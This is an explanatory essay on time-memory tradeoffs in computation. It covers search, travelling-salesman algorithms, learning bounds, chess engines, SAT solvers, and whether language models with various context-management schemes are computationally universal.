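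A search can run on very little memory and still take far too long. In the satisfiability problem, a program has to set the variables in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. With 300 variables, one assignment takes only 300 bits, or 38 bytes, but there are 2³⁰⁰ assignments, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need around 6 × 10⁶⁴ years to test them all. Storing a list of failed assignments would not speed it up, because the machine tests them in order and its counter already shows which ones have failed.

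In practice, programs solve many formulas of this size by deducing from the formula that whole groups of assignments must fail. Nobody has a method that is fast on every formula, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The low-memory argument therefore depends heavily on knowledge to narrow the search. A program that tests a million candidates a second gets through about 2⁴⁵ of them in a year. To find a single solution among 2³⁰⁰ candidates in that time, it would need enough knowledge to narrow the field by a factor of 2²⁵⁵ before testing anything. If there are many solutions it needs less, but for most hard problems knowledge still has to rule out nearly all the candidates.

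### Games and very long solutions

Games are harder than puzzles in that a winning strategy needs an answer to everything the opponent might do. The strategy can therefore be far too long to write down, and as far as anyone knows there is often no short proof that it exists. But if the game has a limited length, a program can still work out who wins without much memory.

Suppose two players take turns setting the variables in a formula, and the first player wins if it comes out true. According to lecture notes from UMass Amherst, the first player has a winning strategy exactly when a certain quantified formula is true. This formula states that there is a value for the first variable such that, for every value of the second, there is a value for the third, and so on. Satisfiability is the special case in which the second player never gets a turn. The method in *Space Complexity*, a set of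 course notes, sets the first variable to false, evaluates the rest of the formula in the same way, then repeats this with the variable set to true. At least one value must succeed on each of the first player's turns, and both must succeed on each of the second player's. The program reuses the same memory for both attempts, so it needs to store only the current value of each variable and its place in the search.

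The same method would work for chess. If we limit a game to 100 moves by each player, a depth-first search holds about 200 positions, which fit in 8 kilobytes, and that is enough memory to play perfectly. But with about 35 legal moves in a typical position, the program would have to go through roughly 10³⁰⁹ games.

Depth-first search stores its whole path, which is a problem if the path is enormous. Slides from the University of Washington show how to avoid this by turning the search for a route into a game. One player claims that a route exists and names a position halfway along it. The other player picks whichever half they doubt, and they repeat the process on that half. If it takes *S* bits to describe a position, there are at most 2ˢ positions, so after about *S* rounds they are arguing over a single move, which is easy to check. A program that evaluates the whole game stores two or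 three positions for each round, so it needs memory of order *S*². With *S* = 1,000 that is a few hundred kilobytes, even if the shortest route has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ moves. However, the program has to try every possible halfway point, so when the route is short it takes vastly longer than an ordinary search.

### Finding a connection by walking at random

In these examples the memory grows at least in proportion to the length of the solution or the size of a position. One important problem can be solved with much less. Suppose a robot has to find out whether any route connects two rooms in a building with a million rooms. It could mark every room it visits, which takes a million bits. Or it could choose a corridor at random in each room and keep walking. It would then have to remember only which room it is in, which room it is looking for, and how many steps it has taken, and these fit in under 100 bits.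 Mathematically, the building is an undirected graph, a set of points with two-way connections between some of them, and the memory grows with the logarithm of the number of points.

To see how long this takes, suppose the robot can reach at most *N* rooms, joined by at most *M* corridors. Over a long walk, it crosses every corridor equally often in each direction, so it makes any particular crossing at least once every 2*M* steps on average. Getting from one end of a corridor to the other therefore takes at most 2*M* steps on average. If there is a route to the other room, it needs at most *N* − 1 corridors, so the robot gets there within 2*M*(*N* − 1) steps on average. Romas Aleliunas, Richard Karp and colleagues published this bound in 1979. For a million rooms with three corridors each, it comes to 3 × 10¹² steps, compared with a few million for a robot that marks the rooms.

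The robot can never be certain that there is no route. If a route exists, the chance of missing it is at most a half when the robot walks for twice the bound on the average number of steps, and the chance that 20 such walks all miss it is below one in a million. Omer Reingold later found a method that uses a similar amount of memory and makes no random choices.

In an appendix, Madaan and colleagues apply this result to language models. They compare a model that writes more text than fits in its context window to a randomized machine with bounded space, because the model has limited memory and usually picks its words partly at random. They then imagine a graph of knowledge in which the model can tell whether any two points are directly connected. Such a model could walk through the graph "in its mind" to find out whether two distant points are connected, without needing the graph in its context.

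This comes close to supporting the low-memory argument, because the weights hold the knowledge and the working memory holds only the current position. But it is an analogy, and the appendix includes no experiment to test it. The model would have to judge single connections reliably over a very long walk, which could take far too long. With a billion points and ten connections each, the bound is about 10¹⁹ steps, or 30 billion years at ten steps a second. A well-connected graph would take only around a billion steps, or about three years. The robot also keeps no record of its route. A proof requires that route, so something outside the model would have to write it down.

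A random walk can also take far longer when some connections run only one way. If each of 300 rooms in a line has one door to the next room and a one-way door back to the start, a random walker reaches the end only after choosing correctly about 300 times in a row, which takes around 2³⁰⁰ steps. Some long proofs may be more like this than like a building with two-way corridors, because one wrong step can make everything after it useless.

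### Any computation in much less memory

Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved a more general result, which covers all computations, not only searches. If a multitape Turing machine, which has several memory tapes instead of one, solves a problem in *t* steps, another machine can solve it with memory of order √(*t* log *t*). In *t* steps a machine can fill about *t* cells of tape, so that much memory is always enough. In the 1970s, John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant reduced this bound to *t*/log *t*. Williams writes that for decades people commonly believed that nobody could reduce it to any power of *t* below one.

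The table shows roughly what this means, ignoring constant factors and using logarithms to base 2.

| Steps | Cells used directly | Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 50,000 | 4,500 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 33 million | 170,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 25 billion | 6.3 million |

The proof divides the *t* steps into time blocks of *b* steps each, and the tapes into blocks of *b* cells. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant had shown how to rearrange a machine, with little slowdown, so that it stays within one block of each tape during each time block. To redo the steps in a time block, a program needs only the machine's state when the time block began and the contents of those tape blocks when the machine last left them.

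We can therefore work backwards from the end. The last time block gives the answer, and it depends on a few earlier results. Each of those depends on a few others, and so on back to the input. These dependencies form a tree with about *t*/*b* levels. The same result can appear in many places, so the tree is exponentially large, but the program never writes it out. Instead, it recomputes each result each time it comes up.

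Finding the value at the top of such a tree is called the Tree Evaluation problem. The obvious depth-first method stores a few *b*-bit results at every level. With *t*/*b* levels, this takes about *t* bits, so it saves no memory. James Cook and Ian Mertz published a better method in 2024, in which all the levels share one workspace of a few *b*-bit blocks and each level has only about log *b* bits to itself.

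The levels can share because a program can calculate in memory that is already in use. Suppose a register holds a number *x* that another level still needs, and we want to use it for a new number *v*. We can add *v* to get *x* + *v*, and later change the sign of *x* to get −*x* + *v*. The average of the two is *v*, whatever *x* was, and we can undo these changes afterwards to get *x* back. This is enough if the next calculation only adds its inputs together or multiplies them by constants. For other calculations, Cook and Mertz write the function as a polynomial *P* and use more multipliers than 1 and −1. In a suitable finite number system there is a number ω whose powers up to ω*ᵐ* = 1 are all different, and if the degree of *P* is less than *m*,

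*P*(ω*x* + *v*) + *P*(ω²*x* + *v*) + … + *P*(ω*ᵐx* + *v*) = *P*(*v*),

because all the terms containing *x* cancel.

The method needs about *b* bits for the workspace and (*t*/*b*) log *b* bits for the levels of the tree. Larger blocks make the workspace bigger and the tree shorter, and total memory is lowest when *b* is about √(*t* log *t*). The program has no record beforehand of which tape blocks the machine will visit, so it runs a generate-and-test search through all the possible patterns of movement between blocks. A wrong pattern produces a failure mark at the top of the tree, and the program tries the next one.

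Williams's theorem covers logic circuits and programs whose sequence of memory accesses is easy to predict. The arithmetic in a standard transformer is predictable in this way, because the text affects which numbers the model multiplies but not the order in which it fetches them. Williams could not extend the theorem to every program on an ordinary computer, which can jump to any address in its memory. For circuits, *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025) shows that a circuit with *s* gates can be evaluated in memory of order √(*s* log *s*).

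So for the kinds of machine that the theorem covers, any problem that a machine with a huge memory can solve quickly can also be solved by a machine with far less memory. But the memory still has to grow with the length of the computation, and the machine with less of it may take extremely long. In the Cook–Mertz method, the time to evaluate a single node of the tree is exponential in *b*. For a computation of a million steps, *b* is about 4,500, and 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ has more than 1,300 digits. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) describes a variant with a slightly smaller exponent, but it has to borrow a lot of memory that already holds other data, and its running time is still exponential in a little more than √*t*. Williams leaves open whether a program could save less memory but run much faster.

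## What does a search lose by forgetting?

Depth-first search forgets every position it backs out of, so it explores the same position again each time another route leads there. This wasted time is the basis of complexity theory's most serious objection to the low-memory argument.

### Many routes to the same place

Suppose a town's streets form a square grid, 20 blocks on each side, with 441 street corners. Someone walks from the south-west corner to the north-east corner, going only north or east. Every route has 40 blocks, 20 of them northward, so there are about 138 billion routes. A depth-first search that remembers only its current route would follow all of them and arrive at street corners 538 billion times, which takes six days at a million arrivals a second. A search that marks each corner on its first visit needs one bit per corner, or 56 bytes, and finishes in under a millisecond.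 The number of corners grows only with the square of the grid's side, but the time to search them without marking them can grow exponentially. Holte, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, also uses a grid to make this point.

Knowledge can sometimes replace this memory. If the walker never turns east after going north, there is only one permitted route to each corner, and the search visits 441 corners without keeping a record. Korf and Taylor (1996), in *Finding Optimal Solutions to the Twenty-Four Puzzle*, used this idea on a five-by-five version of the Fifteen Puzzle. In these puzzles, moving the gap six steps clockwise around a two-by-two block has the same result as moving it six steps anticlockwise. A program can find such pairs beforehand and build a small finite automaton that forbids one sequence of each pair. This works only where the repetition is regular. If roadworks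 close a street, they block the only permitted route to some corners, even though other routes are still open.

A random walk, which needs hardly any memory, also avoids most of the waste if the streets are two-way. The grid has 840 blocks of street, so the bound for random walks gives an average of at most 2 × 840 × 440, or about 740,000, steps to reach any given corner. The loss from forgetting therefore depends on the search method as well as the problem.

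### Twenty cities, three ways

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start, given the distances between the cities. The simplest method is to try every order. With 20 cities and a fixed starting point, there are 19! orders, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷, but a program using this method stores only the current order and the best one so far.

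Richard Bellman, and independently Michael Held and Richard Karp, published a much faster method in 1962. Lipton (2012), in *inexact remarks on exact tsp algorithms*, calls it the first nontrivial progress on the problem. Suppose the salesman has visited ten cities since leaving home and is now in an eleventh. The best way to finish depends on which cities he has visited and where he is, but not on the order of the first ten. Those ten have 10! possible orders, about 3.6 million, and the program needs to keep only the shortest. For each set of cities *S* and each last city *c*, it stores the length *L*(*S*, *c*) of the shortest route from home through all of *S* to *c*:

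*L*(*S*, *c*) = the smallest value of *L*(*S* without *c*, *c*′) + *d*(*c*′, *c*),

where *d* is the distance between two cities and *c*′ can be any other city in *S* except home. The program fills in the table from small sets to large ones. Dallant and Kozma (2026), in *Improved space-time tradeoff for TSP via extremal set systems*, give upper limits of *n* × 2ⁿ entries and about *n*² × 2ⁿ steps for *n* cities. For 20 cities that is 21 million entries, or 84 megabytes at four bytes each, and 420 million steps.

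Yuri Gurevich and Saharon Shelah found a method in 1987 that needs hardly any memory. The program chooses which half of the cities come first on the route, solves each half in the same way, joins the two halves, and keeps the result if it is the best so far. Then it erases its working and tries the next choice. Ameli, Nederlof and Wang (2026), in *Improved Space-Time Tradeoffs for Permutation Problems via Extremal Combinatorics*, describe a version in which the number of times the program calls itself satisfies

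*T*(*N*) ≤ 2 × 2ᴺ × *T*(*N*/2, rounded up), with *T* = 1 for three cities or fewer.

For 20 cities, the recurrence gives an upper bound of 2²¹ × 2¹¹ × 2⁶ = 2³⁸ calls, or about 270 billion. This bound is too high because the recurrence overestimates the number of ways to divide the cities. Ten cities can be chosen out of 20 in only 184,756 ways, and with exact counts the program makes about 3.9 billion calls. Trying all the ways to join the halves brings the total to about 76 billion steps.

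| Method | Steps for 20 cities | Numbers stored | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | about 40 | 3.9 years |
| Gurevich and Shelah | 7.6 × 10¹⁰ | under 1,000 | 76 seconds |
| Bellman, Held and Karp | at most 4.2 × 10⁸ | at most 2.1 × 10⁷ | 0.4 seconds |

Gurevich and Shelah's method solves each group of five cities about 12,000 times, because it doesn't store the answer. It is still over a million times faster than trying every order, so most of the improvement at this size comes from organising the search well. Storing the answers in the table makes the search about 180 times faster again.

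The table saves much more time on larger problems, because its running time grows roughly as 2ⁿ, while the low-memory method's grows roughly as 4ⁿ. With 40 cities, the table method would take up to 20 days and fill up to 176 terabytes. Gurevich and Shelah's low-memory method would still store only a few thousand numbers but run for over 600,000 years. Dallant and Kozma write that exponential memory is generally a greater obstacle in practice than exponential time. Quantum computers might also need exponential memory, since *Quantum Space-Time Tradeoffs for TSP and Hypercube Path via Extremal Set Systems* (2026) cites an algorithm whose time and memory both grow as 1.728ⁿ.

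A program can combine the two methods by splitting the cities a few times and then switching to tables. If time grows as *T*ⁿ and memory as *S*ⁿ, then *T* × *S* is 4 for both original methods and for these combinations. Mikko Koivisto and Pekka Parviainen reduced the product to 3.93 in 2010, and nobody improved on this until 2026. In the simplest version of Dallant and Kozma's method, the program picks half of the cities at random. It then considers only tours whose first 44.5 per cent uses only cities from that half and whose last 44.5 per cent uses only the others. Far fewer sets of cities can begin such a tour, so the table needs only about 2ⁿᐟ² entries. The shortest tour usually isn't among these, so the program repeats the search with about 1.85ⁿ random halves, reusing the same memory.

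A more refined version reached a product of 3.572. For 40 cities, that makes the search about 90 times faster than the older combinations with the same memory, ignoring smaller factors. Ameli and colleagues then lowered the product to 3.1861. Andoni, Dallant and colleagues (2026) lowered it to 3.1819 in *Optimal chain density, entropy, and space-time tradeoffs for the TSP*, with help from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5, and proved that methods of this type cannot get below 3.1818.

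That limit doesn't apply to other types of method. As Ameli and colleagues point out, nobody knows whether an algorithm could solve the travelling salesman problem in time 2ⁿ with only polynomial memory. When a program can reread its input, researchers have proved only weak limits on how much forgetting must slow it down. In 2016, the complexity theorist Ran Raz wrote that nobody had proved that such a computation needs at least quadratic time, even if its memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The best known methods for the travelling salesman problem lose a lot of time by forgetting, but a better method might avoid that loss.

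These figures are also for the worst case. In 2006, researchers used a program called Concorde to prove that they had the shortest tour of 85,900 points in a circuit-design problem. The table method would have needed more than 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries. Concorde uses mathematical facts about tours to rule out nearly all possible tours.

### Data that go past only once

For some learning problems, a learner without enough memory provably needs far more data. In *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, Raz (2016) studied a learner that has to find a hidden string of *n* bits. Each sample consists of a random string of *n* bits and a parity bit. The parity bit is 0 if the hidden string has an even number of 1s at the positions where the random string has a 1, and 1 if that number is odd. The learner sees each sample once and can return only to samples it has stored.

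Suppose the hidden string is 101. The random string 110 picks out the first two bits, which contain one 1, so the parity is 1. Two more samples might be 011 with parity 1 and 111 with parity 0. If we call the hidden bits *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and count only whether a sum is odd or even, the samples give three equations:

*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1, *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 1, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the third cancels *x*₁ and *x*₂, because twice any whole number is even, and leaves *x*₃ = 1. The second equation then gives *x*₂ = 0, and the first gives *x*₁ = 1.

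This method is Gaussian elimination. For longer strings, the learner uses its stored equations to simplify each new one, then stores the result if it adds anything new. It needs slightly more than *n* samples on average and stores up to *n* equations of *n* + 1 bits each. For *n* = 1,000, that is about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A more compact version needs about *n*²/4 bits, or 31 kilobytes. The low-memory alternative is generate-and-test, in which the learner guesses the whole string and checks it against new samples. This needs little more than *n* bits of memory, but for *n* = 1,000 there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible guesses.

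Raz proved that any learner with less than *n*²/25 bits of memory needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with *n*. For *n* = 1,000, that threshold is only 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. Raz's theorem doesn't specify the rate of growth, but *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) gives a lower bound of 2ⁿᐟ²⁵ samples. For *n* = 1,000, that would be about a trillion samples, compared with about a thousand for Gaussian elimination. For *n* = 10,000, a learner with less than 500 kilobytes would need at least 2⁴⁰⁰ samples, a number with 121 digits.

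The proof relies on a small memory having too few possible states. A learner that has made real progress must be in a state that corresponds to a particular set of about *n*/5 equations. The chance that random samples produce any one such set is only about 1 in 2^(*cn*²), where *c* is a constant. If the memory has fewer than 2^(*cn*²) states, the chance of reaching any of the useful ones is still tiny. Most of the proof deals with learners that store something other than exact equations. Raz shows that sets of equations can approximate their states too.

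The bound is this strong because the learner can't reread the samples. If it could reread them as often as it liked, it could solve the equations with Doug Wiedemann's 1986 algorithm, using memory roughly proportional to *n* and about *n*³ steps. The number of passes that algorithm makes through the samples grows with *n*. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) extends the result to learners that make a fixed number of passes, so a few rereadings are not enough.

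Other researchers have extended Raz's result to more kinds of learning. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* lists extensions to hidden strings with only a few 1s and to a large class of other problems. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) covers low-degree polynomials, and *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) covers samples that are sometimes wrong. Gaussian elimination fails on these noisy samples because adding equations together accumulates their errors. Nobody knows a fast method for learning noisy parities, even with plenty of memory.

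The amounts of memory in Raz's theorem are small by present standards. The recurrent state in the earlier example was 37.7 megabytes. If a model could use every bit of it, it could run the compact form of elimination on hidden strings of up to about 35,000 bits, and Raz's bound would only start to apply at about 87,000 bits. Raz also proposed using the theorem for encryption, with the hidden string as a secret key that an eavesdropper with too little memory cannot work out. The key would have to be about 14 million bits long to be safe against an eavesdropper with one terabyte of memory.

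### Transposition tables in chess

Chess players can reach the same position by playing the same moves in a different order. Chess programs therefore keep a transposition table, a list of positions they have already examined. *Transposition Tables* (2026) describes the one in Stockfish, a leading program. Each 10-byte entry holds the best move found, two scores, the search depth, and part of a code that identifies the position. If Stockfish reaches the position again, it can often reuse a stored score, and otherwise it can at least try the stored move first. When the table is full, new entries overwrite old ones.

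*Useful data*, a page of test results for Stockfish, reports how many Elo points the engine loses with a smaller hash table. Elo is a rating scale on which a player rated 100 points below an opponent should score about 36 per cent. The results below are for Stockfish 15.1, with one or four minutes per player plus a small addition for each move. The first setting in each column is the baseline, and the errors are between 4 and 13 points.

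| Size | Positions stored | Elo change, one-minute games | Elo change, four-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 MB | 27 million | not tested | 0 |
| 64 MB | 6.7 million | 0 | −1 |
| 16 MB | 1.7 million | +1 | −21 |
| 4 MB | 420,000 | −22 | −52 |
| 1 MB | 100,000 | −48 | −95 |

In the four-minute games, reducing the table to a quarter of its size made no measurable difference, and reducing it to 1/256 lost 95 points. In an older test on the same page, eight times as much thinking time gained 218 points. The comparison is rough because the versions and openings differed, but time seems to matter much more than memory here. Tests with other programs also suggest this. In *Hash experiment*, fastgm found little difference between 128 and 2,048 megabytes for Komodo Dragon in games of two minutes plus a second per move. A contributor to the forum thread *I tested berserk 2M hash against 256M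 hash at 1M nodes* measured a slowdown only when the table was smaller than a tenth of the number of positions searched. With the best rule for overwriting entries, the table had to be 4,096 times larger to double the speed.

However, longer searches need more memory. Limiting the table to one megabyte weakened play twice as much in the four-minute games as in the one-minute games. Stockfish's developers recommend 64 megabytes for one-minute games, 192 megabytes for three-minute games, and as much as the computer can spare for deep analysis. In the low-memory argument, the searcher has a very long time, so tests with games of a few minutes probably understate how much the searcher would lose by forgetting.

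Some lists of chess programs rated Stockfish 15.1 above 4,000, while no human has reached 2,900. The developers warn that the two scales are not comparable, but the program would still be far ahead of any person after losing 95 points. In chess, at least, a program can be superhuman with a record of about 100,000 positions, although it also relies on a large evaluation network, which counts as knowledge.

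### What SAT solvers learn and delete

SAT solvers look for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, and the best ones store facts they discover during the search. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of several conditions to hold. A basic solver sets variables one at a time and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Suppose that setting *a* and *b* both to true always leads to a contradiction, but the solver sets 20 unrelated variables between them. Without a record of the cause, it could reach the same contradiction 2²⁰ times, or about a million. A solver with conflict-driven clause learning traces the contradiction back to *a* and *b* and adds a clause requiring at least one of them to be false, which prevents it from repeating the mistake.

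In this setting, forgetting can provably make a search much slower. Eli Ben-Sasson, Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson constructed contradictory formulas that have short proofs if the prover can reuse intermediate results. A basic depth-first solver, which forgets those results, takes almost exponentially long on the same formulas. The result applies only to solvers that use one standard rule of deduction, so a solver that forgets them but reasons differently might still be fast.

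A solver cannot keep everything it learns, though. The number of learned clauses can be exponential in the worst case (Lonlac and Mephu Nguifo, 2017, *Towards Learned Clauses Database Reduction Strategies Based on Dominance Relationship*). If a solver learned 5,000 clauses a second, with 40 conditions in each and four bytes per condition, it would fill about 3 gigabytes an hour. It would also have to check more and more clauses after every choice. Solvers have therefore deleted clauses since the 1990s, and *Revisiting the Learned Clauses Database Reduction Strategies* (2014) describes several rules for choosing which to delete. BerkMin discarded the oldest clauses first but kept those with fewer than eight conditions. Glucose gives priority to clauses that involve few separate stages of the search, because these are more likely to be useful again.

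Deletion may do more than save time and space. *Too much information* (2022) argues that solvers need to forget, but notes that theorists do not fully understand how learning and deletion interact. A solver could therefore work best with less memory than the hardware allows.

A proof from 2016 illustrates how much a solver can discard. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that the whole numbers from 1 to *N* can be sorted into two groups, neither containing three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², if *N* is at most 7,824 but not if it is larger. Their solvers ran for about two days on 800 processor cores, and the full proof, which records the learned clauses, took up about 200 terabytes. But they had divided the problem into about a million parts, which averaged about 200 megabytes of proof each, and a solver could discard the clauses from one part before starting the next.

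### Which results are worth keeping?

Mathematicians and inventors also meet the same subproblems repeatedly, which is why a mathematician proves a lemma once and then cites it. Byrnes imagined an invention that rests on 500 insights. Suppose each insight builds on the two before it. A searcher that kept none of them would have to derive each one again every time it needed it, and reaching the last would take more than 10¹⁰⁴ derivations. If it wrote a page about each, it would need only 500 derivations and 500 pages, or about 1.5 megabytes. Keeping the latest two pages would be enough in this example, but in real research nobody knows in advance which results they will need again.

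So the second premise of the low-memory argument is wrong for problems like this. A searcher that keeps only its current candidate and the verifier's verdict would be far too slow, so it must also keep useful intermediate results. The premise is also wrong when the searcher sees data only once, because it cannot recompute a fact whose source is gone. The argument can still hold if the useful results are few. A few megabytes of notes or a few hundred megabytes of chess positions take up little of an ordinary laptop's memory.

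Some methods need more memory than anyone has, such as the table for 40 or 50 cities. A thousand times as much memory would add only about ten cities. People cannot store such tables either, so a machine could outperform them without one. The harder requirement is to recognise which results will be useful later, and for this both chess programs and SAT solvers depend on rules that people refined over decades.

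## Does finite memory rule out general computation?

The computability objection starts from the fact that any device with a fixed memory is a finite automaton, and no finite automaton can solve certain simple problems for inputs of every length. A search that runs short of memory can often manage by choosing well what to delete, but this doesn't remove the limit. Logrus Global's *Why no AGI can be built with language models* draws the strong conclusion that a language model that isn't Turing-complete cannot be a general-purpose reasoner.

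### Comparing two strings

Computer scientists call any set of strings a language. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in it and rejects all others. A language is regular if some finite automaton recognises it. Strings with an even number of 1s form a regular language, because one bit is enough to record whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Strings of the form *x*#*x*, where *x* is any sequence of bits and # is a marker, do not form a regular language, and we can prove this by counting.

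Suppose a device with *b* bits of memory reads such a string from left to right. If the first half has *n* bits, there are 2ⁿ possible first halves, but the device can be in at most 2ᵇ states when it reaches the marker. If *n* is larger than *b*, at least two different first halves, *x* and *y*, leave it in the same state. It must then give the same answer to *x*#*x* and *y*#*x*, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

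For example, a device with two bits of memory might store the last two bits it has read. It has four states, but there are eight strings of three bits. The strings 010 and 110 leave it in the same state, so it either accepts both 010#010 and 110#010 or rejects both. A device that stored the first two bits instead would fail to distinguish a different pair.

Any fixed memory limits the length of the strings a model can compare, though the limit can be high. The recurrent state in the earlier example holds about 302 million bits, so a model with that state could not compare all pairs of strings longer than that. A window of 131,072 tokens holds about 2.25 million bits of text.

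The order of the input also matters. An automaton cannot check sums of every length if it reads the first number, then the second, then the total, because it would have to remember the whole first number. If the digits arrive in columns, starting with the units, it only has to remember the carry, which takes one bit in binary.

### Rereading and counting

The proof assumes that the device reads its input once, but a device with a fixed memory recognises only regular languages even if it can go back and reread.

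To see why, suppose a device has four states and gives its answer at the right-hand end of the input. The first half of the input can affect the result only through the state in which the device leaves it. A table of five entries therefore describes a first half completely. One entry records the state in which the device first leaves, and the other four record the state in which it next leaves if it goes back in each of its four states. Each entry has five possible values, which are the four states and never leaving. That allows at most 5⁵ = 3,125 different tables, but there are 4,096 possible first halves of 12 bits. At least two of them must have the same table, and the device cannot tell those two apart however often it rereads them.

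Such a device lacks a record of its position. With a counter, it can look up the first bit of each string, compare them, add one to the counter and go on to the second. For strings of a billion bits, the counter takes 30 bits and the whole procedure needs about 100 bits. A counter for strings of *n* bits takes about log₂ *n* bits, so doubling the length adds only one bit. The memory still has to grow, but a 64-bit counter could number every bit in two million terabytes of text. A language model that can retrieve any part of a file by its position could write such a number in 20 digits.

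A device that reads its input only once can still compare two long strings with little memory if it may occasionally be wrong. It treats each string as a large binary number, picks a random prime below 2⁶⁴, and stores only the remainder after dividing by that prime. As each bit arrives, it doubles the remainder, adds the new bit, and subtracts the prime if necessary. If two strings of a billion bits differ, their remainders match only if the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. That difference has at most a billion prime factors, and there are about 4 × 10¹⁷ primes to choose from, so the chance of an error is below one in 400 million. The prime and the two remainders fit in about 25 bytes. The counting proof's requirement of a billion bits for the same strings applies only to devices that must never be wrong.

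### One model or a family of models

Many papers claim to prove that transformers are Turing-complete, which seems to contradict the finite-automaton argument. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, explain most of the contradiction by noting that the proofs use a different model for each input length. As the input grows, the proof needs a wider context window, more precise internal numbers, or both. For example, *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, by Li and Wang, lets the window grow with the memory the simulated machine uses. All 14 such works that Cui and colleagues list need a growing window, and 12 also need growing precision.

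They compare this with logic circuits. If a Turing machine can solve a problem, engineers could build one circuit that solves it for inputs of 10 bits, another for 11 bits, and so on. But each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so none is a general computer. Proofs of this kind can help determine how much context or precision a problem needs, but they don't establish that one model, with the context window and precision it has when people use it, can run every program.

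A blog post by Hessameddin Akhlaghpour, *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023), prompted the paper. Akhlaghpour reviewed 16 papers and judged that five wrongly claimed Turing-completeness and eight had changed the transformer in essential ways, with some papers in both groups. He at first thought the question was easy to settle because a finite-state machine could simulate any transformer, but he withdrew this argument in the October 2024 version. The same weights can in principle process text of any length, although perhaps not well, so the architecture itself has no maximum window. This is consistent with the result of Cui and colleagues, which concerns a model deployed with a particular window.

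### What happens to old text

When a deployed model's text outgrows its window, the harness has to handle the excess. Cui and colleagues show that how it does this can matter more than the model. They consider a system with a fixed transformer, a fixed rule for choosing each token, and a fixed method of context management. They limit the harness to a fixed amount of memory besides the text, and to simple operations such as taking tokens from the front or adding them at the end. Without these limits, the harness could run Python programs, which would make the system Turing-complete whatever the model does.

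In one method, the model writes a summary of limited length when the window is nearly full. The summary replaces the text it covers, making room for more of the input. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can simulate this, because it needs only enough memory for the window's contents and the arithmetic that produces one token, and it never has to go back in the input. The system can therefore recognise only regular languages, even if it picks its tokens at random.

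Better summaries would not remove this limit. A summary of 1,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 150,000, can carry at most about 2.1 kilobytes of information. If the original contains more than that, some different originals must have the same summary. The proof assumes that the original is no longer available. Many programming agents also summarise their context, but they can usually reopen their files, so the result doesn't apply to them as a whole.

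Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, analysed a method that loses none of the text. The software keeps the text in a queue, which can be much longer than the window. The model reads the first few tokens, and the software adds the model's output to the back of the queue, then removes the first token. If the model copies the first token each time, every token eventually returns to the front.

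A window of two tokens is enough to run a Turing machine this way. Each token in the queue stands for one cell of the machine's tape, and the token for the cell under the machine's head is marked with the machine's current state. In the following example, an asterisk stands for the mark, and the model moves it one place left, from C to B.

| Queue | The model reads | The model writes |
|---|---|---|
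| A B C* D | A B | A |
| B C* D A | B C* | B* |
| C* D A B* | C* D | C |
| D A B* C | | |

Moving the mark to the right is much harder. When the model rewrites a token, it can see only the token to its right, so information can travel only to the left. To reach its right-hand neighbour, the mark must go nearly all the way round the circle, and the model needs further marks to record where it started and when to stop. In a queue of *n* tokens this takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + *n* + 1 steps, compared with *n* − 1 for a move to the left. With 1,000 tokens, one move to the right takes about a billion steps, or nearly four months at 100 tokens a second. The construction shows what is possible, but it is too slow for practical use.

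Each step adds one token and removes one, so the queue never gets longer. Its memory is proportional to the length of the input, and Cui and colleagues prove that the system is exactly as powerful as a Turing machine with that much memory. Such a machine can compare strings of any length or try every assignment for a logical formula. If the model is sometimes allowed to write two tokens in one step, the queue can grow, and the system can simulate any Turing machine. It needs the second token only when the machine's head reaches the end of the tape used so far and needs a new cell.

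An external store gives the same power more directly, because the software can save and fetch items by name.

| What the software does with text | Memory available | What the system can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces old text with a summary | fixed | at most what a finite automaton can |
| Adds one token to a queue and removes one | proportional to the input | exactly what a Turing machine can with that much memory |
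| Adds one or two tokens and removes one | unlimited | everything a Turing machine can |
| Reads from and writes to an external store | unlimited | everything a Turing machine can |

### Tests with real models

These results concern expressivity, but *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) also showed that an existing language model can carry out the steps. Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to an external store and had it simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine if its tape contains a description of that machine. The universal machine had 15 states and two tape symbols, and the external store held the tape and one prompt for each state.

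At each step, the software inserts the symbol under the machine's head into the prompt for the current state. The model replies with the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state, and the software saves these. The software stores the head's position as a whole number and adds or subtracts one when the head moves. The model retains nothing between calls. There are only 29 prompts, because one state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads. Schuurmans set the model always to choose its most probable token, so a given prompt always produces the same answer. He checked all 29 answers, which was enough to cover computations of any length.

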